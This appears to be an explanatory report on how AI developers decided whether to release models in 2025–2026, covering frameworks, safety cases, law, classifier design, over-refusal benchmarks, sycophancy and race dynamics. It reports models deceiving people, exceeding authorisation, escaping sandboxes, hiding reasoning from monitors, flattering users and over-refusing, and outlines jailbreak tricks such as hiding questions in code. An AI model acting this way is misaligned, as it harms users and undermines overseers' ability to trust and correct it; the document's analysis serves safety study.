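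OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated Critical, the top of its scale, if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It requires such safeguards during development as well. For cyberattacks, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal. OpenAI decided that it could meet the safeguard requirement by restricting who can use the dangerous abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of vetted testers can use the restricted abilities.

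Restriction has strong advantages here. Most customers never need to break into a network, so they lose little, and the defenders who do need to can apply for access. But restriction depends on the safeguards, because the public model still has the ability to break in. By late 2025, AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

Restricting users also does less to protect against a model that acts on its own, as Astra did in AISI's hacking exercise. Turning away hackers gives no protection against an attack the model starts itself. The classifiers, which AISI had switched off, may catch such an attack when they are on.

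### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It shelved the model on 28 September because, in internal tests, the model deceived people and went beyond what they had authorised it to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

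A developer can restrict the Astra whose risk is limited to one subject, because filters can block that subject. It withholds the other because a habit of lying or exceeding authority is harder to block. The model may do either during ordinary tasks, such as booking a flight or tidying a database, and no filter can refuse all of them. Limiting access to vetted testers wouldn't help, because they would be no safer than anyone else.

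Two of the best-known decisions to hold a model back in 2026 owed little to the thresholds in the companies' frameworks. OpenAI's framework sets release thresholds for three dangers, none of which covers a model that deceives its users. Google DeepMind's framework has thresholds for misalignment, and Anthropic's has one for sabotage. OpenAI therefore seems to have withheld GPT-6.1 more through ordinary judgement than through the five steps. The same is true of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic stated in the model's system card (its published report on tests and safeguards) that its scaling policy hadn't required it to keep the model from the public.

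That suggests the companies are willing to stop, but it reflects badly on the frameworks. GPT-6.1 was a fairly easy case, though, because the fault made the model less useful as well as less safe. Businesses don't want an agent that ignores its instructions, so OpenAI would have had trouble selling it. A model that obeys its users perfectly and is also very good at designing pathogens would be a harder test of the company's resolve.

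### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back new models. Much of the coverage confused its decision about training with its decision about release. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to a release, but the article mainly describes a delay in training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei might extend the delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The possible extension applies to the training delay, in which Anthropic moved the start of work on its next model from November to January.

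The pause on release concerns models that already exist. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says more narrowly that the company has put off general release of "some" of its frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* gives the same reason.

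The January date doesn't apply to the release pause. None of these reports gives another date or a score that the safeguards must reach, and none names the models or an outside body that will decide when the safeguards are good enough. "General release" means release to everyone, so Anthropic could still offer the models to vetted customers or use them itself.

Three weeks earlier, on 9 November, Anthropic had released two new models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2, the version with stronger safeguards, is available to all users. Fable 5.2 was therefore a general release of a new frontier model, the kind of release Anthropic later said it had paused.

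The pause most likely applies to stronger models that Anthropic hasn't shown the public. A week before the essay, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their released ones. If so, Fable 5.2 met Anthropic's standard for misuse protection and the stronger models didn't, which would make sense because more capable models need better safeguards. But Anthropic may instead have raised its standard after 9 November. In that case, someone should ask whether Fable 5.2, which is still on sale, would meet the new one.

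Amodei says that delaying launches has been costly, and it probably has. He had already said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). But about two months passed between the public announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the release of Fable 5 in June. Amodei may have been counting from when the model was ready, which outsiders can't check. The November pause is even harder to check, because a company can't easily prove that it would otherwise have launched a model nobody has heard of.

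Version 3.0 did not obviously require the pause, given how close Anthropic's competitors are. A company can evidently pause without a binding pledge, but it is then also free to resume whenever it likes.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it to write the company's software, run its experiments and help train the next model. Developers have always done some of this, which is called internal deployment, but it matters more now that the unreleased models are the most dangerous ones.

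Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. A compromise proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only and let outsiders benefit through narrower products for science, mathematics or business.

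The two dozen sources are anonymous and are a small share of the two companies' thousands of staff. Worried people are also more likely to call a journalist. But their central claim, that the companies have much stronger models they can't yet make safe enough, fits what the companies were doing at the time. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1, and Anthropic announced its pause six days after the article came out.

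Keeping a model inside removes one large source of harm, which is misuse by strangers. Several others remain:

- The model may attack outsiders anyway, as OpenAI's unreleased research model did at Hugging Face.
- Someone may steal the weights, and a thief gets a model without safeguards. Business Today reports that Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computers for its most sensitive weights. That is reassuring about the present and rather alarming about the recent past.
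- A model that helps to build its successor can pass on its faults, or insert new ones, before anyone outside has seen either model.
- Fewer people use the model, so rare faults are more likely to stay hidden.

The third danger grows as the models do more work. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, covers METR's review of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought help from AI explained much of the gain.

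Checking what an internal model is doing may also become harder. Developers rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, this undermines the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders can't tell how often it happens because they can't use the models.

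Anthropic accepted Mills's main point, replying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Those requirements don't quite answer the concern, because a slower release keeps a powerful model inside the company for longer. They help only if they also govern what the company does with the model in the meantime.

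Anthropic has since put a small limit on its own use of new models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes an experimental 14-day wait after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier", during which it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Two weeks is long enough to run a standard set of tests, but it wouldn't have been long enough to catch OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face about two months after the first warning signs. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which Amodei concedes that the wait is much shorter than the one he wants the law to impose.

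### Safety cases

Someone has to argue from a model's test results to the conclusion that it is safe enough, and a document that does this is called a safety case. It states a claim about a particular system in a particular setting, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, British law began to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation in the North Sea. This shifted the burden of proof from the inspector, who previously had to find something wrong with a platform, to the operator, who had to show that it was safe.

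In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments a developer can make that a model is safe into four types. The developer can argue that the model isn't able to cause a disaster, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy and wouldn't try. For very advanced systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers.

For early models such as GPT-2, developers needed only the first argument, that the model couldn't cause serious harm whatever its intentions. Once a model reaches a threshold such as Critical, the developer can no longer make that argument and has to rely on control or trustworthiness. Both are much harder to demonstrate, because tests of them may be unreliable if the model can tell it is being tested.

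Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the model's risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. One piece of evidence came from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

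But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. The improvement could mean that the model behaves better or that it has become better at recognising tests. Anthropic admits that the suspicion makes real behaviour harder to predict, so it also drew on monitoring during training, records of the model's everyday use by staff, interpretability research and tests by three outside groups (AISI, METR and Frontier Design). Unlike a list of results, which would only report the 3.1%, a safety case requires the developer to state the assumption that behaviour in the sandbox predicts behaviour elsewhere, so a reader can see how much depends on it.

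A shared assumption can do a surprising amount of damage. Suppose a developer has two reasons to think that a model won't cause some disaster: tests suggest that it wouldn't try, and monitors would catch it if it did. Each reason has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. Now add a 5% chance that the model can fool the tests and the monitors alike. The chance that both protections fail becomes

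0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06,

or about six times as high. (The numbers are invented.) More tests of the same kind would barely change this, since nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared assumption.

Google DeepMind's framework requires an internal review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a threshold. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research. Anthropic's risk reports serve a similar purpose, but their weakness is that the company writes the argument and does most of the assessment itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says he values the reports from Anthropic and OpenAI because they often contain embarrassing admissions. But he doubts that any rule could get an honest report from a company that wanted to game it.

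### What the law requires before release

No law described here requires developers to get government permission before releasing a model. The laws mostly require developers to write a framework, follow it and report their findings.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. A code of practice sets out one way to comply, and a developer that signs it gives the regulator a report on the model by the time the model is released. METR notes that signatories must define measurable levels of risk based on capabilities, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. This last requirement stops a company from keeping a framework whose highest threshold its models passed long ago.

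California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, so the law is one of the few that cover unreleased models. New York's RAISE Act will impose broadly similar duties from 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

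Making frameworks compulsory has given companies a reason to promise the state less. California can fine a company for breaking its published framework, whereas breaking a voluntary promise does some damage to its reputation. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for Senate Bill 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that the company will submit one document for the law and use another "for real".

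Federal arrangements are mainly voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified method for identifying the most capable models. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) explains that developers can then give the government confidential access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. But the government halted Claude Fable 5 that month, which shows that it can suddenly stop a release even when the developer has met every duty to publish.

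The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to Anthropic's new use of embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same access as staff. If the companies do all this, someone outside the company will see the evidence before a release, which the frameworks alone don't guarantee. But the accord has no legal force, and thezvi reports that the evaluators already at work aren't getting the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

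## Safeguards and usefulness

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, because each company judged that its safeguards would keep dangerous abilities from most users. Safeguards also affect people who mean no harm, mainly in four ways:

- Refusals: the model turns down a harmless request, as commercial models did when Hugging Face wanted help analysing the attack on its own servers.
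- Weaker answers: the user gets a vaguer reply, or one from a less capable model.
- Delay: a filter that has to check a complete answer keeps the user waiting for it.
- Computing cost: checking every request takes chips and electricity, which somebody has to pay for.

### Training for two aims at once

Some of the conflict starts in training. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected two sets of human judgements. Paid workers chose the more helpful and honest of two answers for one set, and for the other they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and judged which reply was worse. The researchers then trained scoring models and assistants on these judgements, using the same method as InstructGPT.

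"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports that helpfulness and harmlessness "often stand in opposition to each other". A model trained only on helpfulness data was far easier to provoke into harmful responses, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was still very helpful and much less harmful.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) illustrates the conflict between helpfulness and safety with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer explains in full, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first is more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, but the second is safer. An annotator who has to pick one winner must decide how much each quality matters, and different annotators may disagree. The researchers therefore asked annotators to rank each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once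 for safety, so that training could reward helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit.

Hardly anyone would object to a refusal in that case, but a model that learns to refuse questions about killing may also refuse to help a crime novelist, or a programmer who asks how to kill a process (stop a running program).

Researchers still find the conflict in newer models. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares scoring models trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both, and finds that training for both leaves a tension inside the model. However, the models trained for harmlessness did better on tests designed to catch answers that look helpful but are misleading or careless.

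### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest, a widely used test of over-refusal, has 250 safe requests that contain alarming words. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that the test pairs them with unsafe requests to check whether a model responds to the user's intent or to a keyword. Without the unsafe requests, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

OR-Bench is much larger. Language models wrote its harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, and the ones that earlier models often refused form a harder subset, OR-Bench-Hard. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes how another language model classifies each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of replies that are direct or indirect refusals.

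*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recent scores on both tests. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that failed.

| Model | XSTest (250 requests) | OR-Bench-Hard (1,319 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 | 23.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 |

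XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between these models. On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 itself refused only 6.2% of the requests, and an external filter blocked another 17.4%. The filter therefore caused nearly three-quarters of the failures, and retraining the model to refuse less would not have prevented those.

OR-Bench-Hard consists of requests that models tend to get wrong, so these scores don't mean that Opus 5 turns away a quarter of its ordinary users. Some of the requests may also be more harmful than their labels suggest. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* filtered OR-Bench by hand and used 962 requests from it.

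A refusal rate alone also can't show whether a model refuses the right things. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 18 models on biology research questions. It scores each model by subtracting its refusal rate on benign questions from its refusal rate on dual-use questions, whose answers could help with either research or a weapon. Suppose one model refuses 40% of dual-use questions and 30% of benign ones, while another refuses 25% and 2%. The first looks more careful but scores only 0.10, while the second scores 0.23. However, the method counts every refusal of a dual-use question as correct, even when the question comes from a virologist with a legitimate project.

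Agents can over-refuse by stopping work unnecessarily. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models had to decide whether to go ahead with an action at work or hold back. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in only 1.0% of those where they should have held back. The benchmark has about twice as many cases designed to expose needless caution as recklessness, but this doesn't explain the gap, because each rate is calculated only from its own kind of case. A low rate of recklessness in office tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate in other work, as Astra's unrequested attacks in AISI's hacking exercise showed.

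### How input and output classifiers work

The filter that blocked requests to Opus 5 is a classifier, a separate model that estimates whether a request or an answer is harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trains classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in plain language. One version permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones.
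2. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for every subject on the list.
3. The researchers translate, reword and disguise these examples, so that the classifier learns to recognise a forbidden question in French or inside a known trick.
4. They add a large stock of harmless requests to reduce false alarms, then train the classifiers on everything.

An input classifier scores each request, and the system blocks the request if the score is above a set threshold. Otherwise the model starts to answer, and after each token an output classifier estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful. If that estimate crosses its own threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Checking the text as it appears avoids most of the delay, because the user can start reading at once.

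Lowering the thresholds blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests. Anthropic set them very strictly in its first prototype, which refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. But 183 active red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing the prototype.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version that refused 44% of requests, too many for a commercial product. The researchers then built a milder version with smaller classifiers and many more examples of harmless content. In a test with 10,000 machine-written attacks, these classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing required rose by 23.7%.

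The extra refusals came to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, few enough to be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Human red-teamers had not yet attacked the milder version when Anthropic published these figures. Anthropic then invited the public to try for a week in February 2025, and 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts. One team found a universal jailbreak near the end. The demo helped attackers by grading their answers automatically, whereas a real criminal would have to try a recipe to find out whether it worked.

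### The 2026 version

Later testing revealed two weaknesses in the classifiers. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through computer code and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". An output classifier couldn't interpret such an answer without seeing the request.

Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of advanced science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

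Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but needed 50% more computation, so they stopped using it on every exchange. In the final system, a probe checks every exchange first. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already calculated while writing, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

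| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious bypasses found per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run a model and has a refusal rate 87% lower than the original's. The saving in computation is large, but the reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. The 87% figure compares the new system's 0.05% with the original's 0.38% from 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third.

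The gain in robustness is also less certain than it appears in the table. Red-teamers found 13 serious bypasses of the older design in 695,000 attempts and one bypass of the final system in 198,000. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between some rounds. Still, red-teamers found no universal jailbreak of the final system in roughly 1,700 hours, and similar protection for a small fraction of the computation is a large improvement even without a gain in robustness.

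### Why an accurate filter still stops mostly honest people

Filters have the same problem as OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's text, because misuse is rare. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It stops

0.95 × 100 = 95 harmful requests and

0.005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 50,000 harmless ones.

Only about one in 527 flagged requests is harmful. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% reduces the number of harmless requests blocked to 5,000, and about one in 54 flagged requests is then harmful. For half the flagged requests to be harmful, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless requests.

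Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. In the original example, the filter is worth having if stopping one harmful request outweighs annoying about 526 honest people. That is clearly true of a request for help with a nerve agent, but clearly not of a request for a tasteless joke. A developer should therefore use strict filters on a few very dangerous subjects and looser ones elsewhere.

The 50,000 false alarms will also be spread unevenly. Most will come from chemists, nurses and security staff, whose ordinary work resembles what the filter is meant to block, and a few of them may trigger it every day.

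A determined attacker can try again after a refusal, while an honest user is more likely to give up. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give a 51% chance of at least one success. Attempts aren't independent in practice, and a developer can investigate an account that keeps setting off the filter.

### Answering the safe part

Developers have tried to reduce the conflict between safety and usefulness by replacing refusals with more useful answers. OpenAI's safe-completions method trains the model to judge whether its answer is safe rather than what the user seems to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training score that rewards help, including indirect help, and penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity. For example, if a landlord asks how burglars get past a certain lock, the model might say that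 the lock is weak and recommend a better one without explaining how to open it.

OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use requests and considerably more helpful, and its answers were less harmful when it failed. GPT-5 also differed from o3 in many other ways, but OpenAI's controlled experiments gave similar results.

The method works well for questions that can be partly answered safely. It is weaker against someone who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, a tactic Anthropic's red-teamers used, because answers that are safe individually may be dangerous together. It also offers little to a professional who needs the details the model leaves out.

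### Passing the request to a weaker model

When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 answered many of the requests that Fable's classifiers flagged, and the user saw a notice of the switch. The reasoning was that letting Opus 4.8 answer added no marginal risk, because anyone could already use it, and gave honest users a good reply instead of none.

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to another model. But false alarms affected some users more than others. Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could pay for Fable and rarely get an answer from it in her own field. Even after Anthropic updated the biology classifier in August, its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advised against using the model for professional biology research.

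The same help page describes some less obvious costs:

- The classifiers check files and search results as well as what the user types, so a user can trigger a switch with text that somebody else wrote.
- The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back.
- Programmers who use the API get no automatic switch unless they set one up.
- Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before giving any answer, including those flagged for biology, to discourage organised attacks.

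Business customers also lost some privacy because Anthropic began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days to look for misuse.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that an attacker who slips slightly past the limit still gets nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

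The margin grew again after US export controls took both models offline on 12 June. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If those findings are right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

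The new classifier also flagged more of honest programmers' harmless requests during routine coding, to guard against something that attackers could do with older models. The precaution wasn't necessarily a mistake, because Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass and the US government may have had information that it didn't publish. Anthropic could hardly have refused to accept the extra false alarms, since the alternative was to leave both models offline.

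### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Giving approved users the version with fewer safeguards has a clear advantage over applying one set of filters to everyone, because a hospital's security team and a criminal may send the same request. No classifier can distinguish them from the words alone, but checking who the user is might make it possible.

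At launch, only existing users of Mythos Preview could use the version with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme for a small number of biologists, which would remove the biology filters but keep the cyber filters. In October 2026 it replaced the invitation-based cyber programme with three tiers, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5, using five attempts at each of ten simulated multi-stage attacks.

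| Access | Who can get it | What it adds | Result of the 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Code review, patching and finding flaws in one's own code | Filters stopped all 50 at the first request |
| Defense | Security teams, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Analysing malicious software, checking whether a flaw is real | Filters stopped 46; 4 succeeded |
| Red Team | Approved organisations | Authorised break-ins, except the most destructive kinds | Filters stopped none; 34 succeeded |
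| Specialized | A few organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Tests on systems such as power grids and flight controls | See below |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, which is the figure for Specialized Access. The Red Team result was practically the same, at 68%, so those users lose almost nothing on tasks of this kind. The test is good evidence that the lower tiers stop attacks, but it doesn't show how often they allow legitimate defensive work, which a hospital would want to know before applying.

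Several groups get limited access or none. According to Anthropic's help pages, independent researchers can apply for Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however skilled they are. Small firms on Anthropic's cheaper plans cannot apply for Red Team Access either. Newcomers with no record of reporting flaws may not qualify at all. A foreign power company that wants the top tier depends on a review involving the US government, which is a concern because export controls barred all foreign nationals from the models in June. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were more than 100 American institutions.

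Developers make these exclusions because an individual's identity and purpose are harder to check than a company's, and someone who lies to get access may do serious damage. But the exclusions also make it harder for some organisations to find flaws in their own systems. The partners in Anthropic's earlier programme found at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in theirs between April and July, while organisations without access had to use weaker tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help to decide which defenders get the best capabilities.

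In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available inside Claude Security, its scanning product, and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A narrow product like this lets customers benefit from the model without giving them unrestricted use of it. This approach could reach far more people than vetting can, but it doesn't help people whose work doesn't fit the product.

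### When the correction is the fault

In February 2024 Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to make images of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature. Image generators often produce mostly white men when asked for a doctor or an executive, and Google had tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms.

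Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, explained in a blog post that the tuning hadn't allowed for requests where showing a range of people was plainly wrong. He also said the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing some harmless requests. Google began letting users generate images of people again that August, starting with paying customers.

The original bias was real, and a varied set of people is a sensible response to a request for "a doctor". Google's mistake was to apply the same correction even when the user had specified who should be in the picture or the historical record made it clear. OpenAI's correction for DALL-E 2 was narrower. It aimed to undo a distortion introduced by OpenAI's own filters, and OpenAI could check the result by counting. Google could have found its mistake by trying a few dozen historical requests, but only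 if it tested for overcorrection as well as for remaining bias.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Helpfulness can also be a fault if a developer measures it by what users like. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

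OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT became more flattering. The company had added a training score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that this score, together with other changes, weakened the main score, which had been holding flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

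The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before launch, and the small number of users who tried it appeared to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's release checks didn't test for it. Managers gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' vague concerns and released the update. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

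The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a test of whether people like a model can't detect a fault that they also like, at least in the short term. A larger sample would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The company admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI could at least act quickly, because the model ran on its own servers. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night staff reduced the flattery by changing the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

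After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the user numbers look good. It kept that promise in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model deceived people.

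## Competition, testing time and attempts to slow down

OpenAI's managers released the flattering version of GPT-4o although some expert testers felt uneasy about it. Looking into that unease would have taken time, and critics of the industry say that competition makes time too expensive. Their argument has three premises:

1. The developer that releases first gains customers, money or influence.
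2. A developer that tests for longer releases later.
3. Rivals will not wait for it.

If all three are true, each developer will test less than all of them would prefer. The table shows why, using invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff, and the second is developer B's.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two companies, A and B, can each test a model before release or rush it out. If B tests, A gets 3 points by testing and 4 by rushing, because rushing wins some of B's customers. If B rushes, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by rushing. B faces the same choice, so each company does better by rushing whatever the other does, and they end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*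 uses the term for the position of the American AI companies.

A fine of 2 for rushing would change the answer, since rushing would then yield 2 instead of 4 against a careful rival and −1 instead of 1 against a careless one. Repeated releases can also help. Suppose each developer tests until the other rushes, and then rushes on every later release. A developer that rushes first gains 1 now and loses 2 on every later release, so rushing is worthwhile only if it cares less than a third as much about the next release as about this one. If B needs three releases to notice that A is rushing, that threshold rises to about 0.69, so an agreement to test is much more fragile when developers can't see each other's tests.

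### Models of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams racing to build an AI so powerful that only the first one matters. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

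Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's skill, including its own, so that each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team raises its safety by a tiny amount *d*, it gains *d* whenever it wins, which is worth *d*/*n* on average. Its chance of winning also falls by *d*/μ, and each lost win costs it *es*, the difference in value between its own victory and a rival's. The gain and the loss balance when

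*s* = μ/(*ne*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With μ = 1 throughout, two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1) each choose a safety level (*s*) of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. If two teams instead value a rival's success half as much as their own, both choose full safety.

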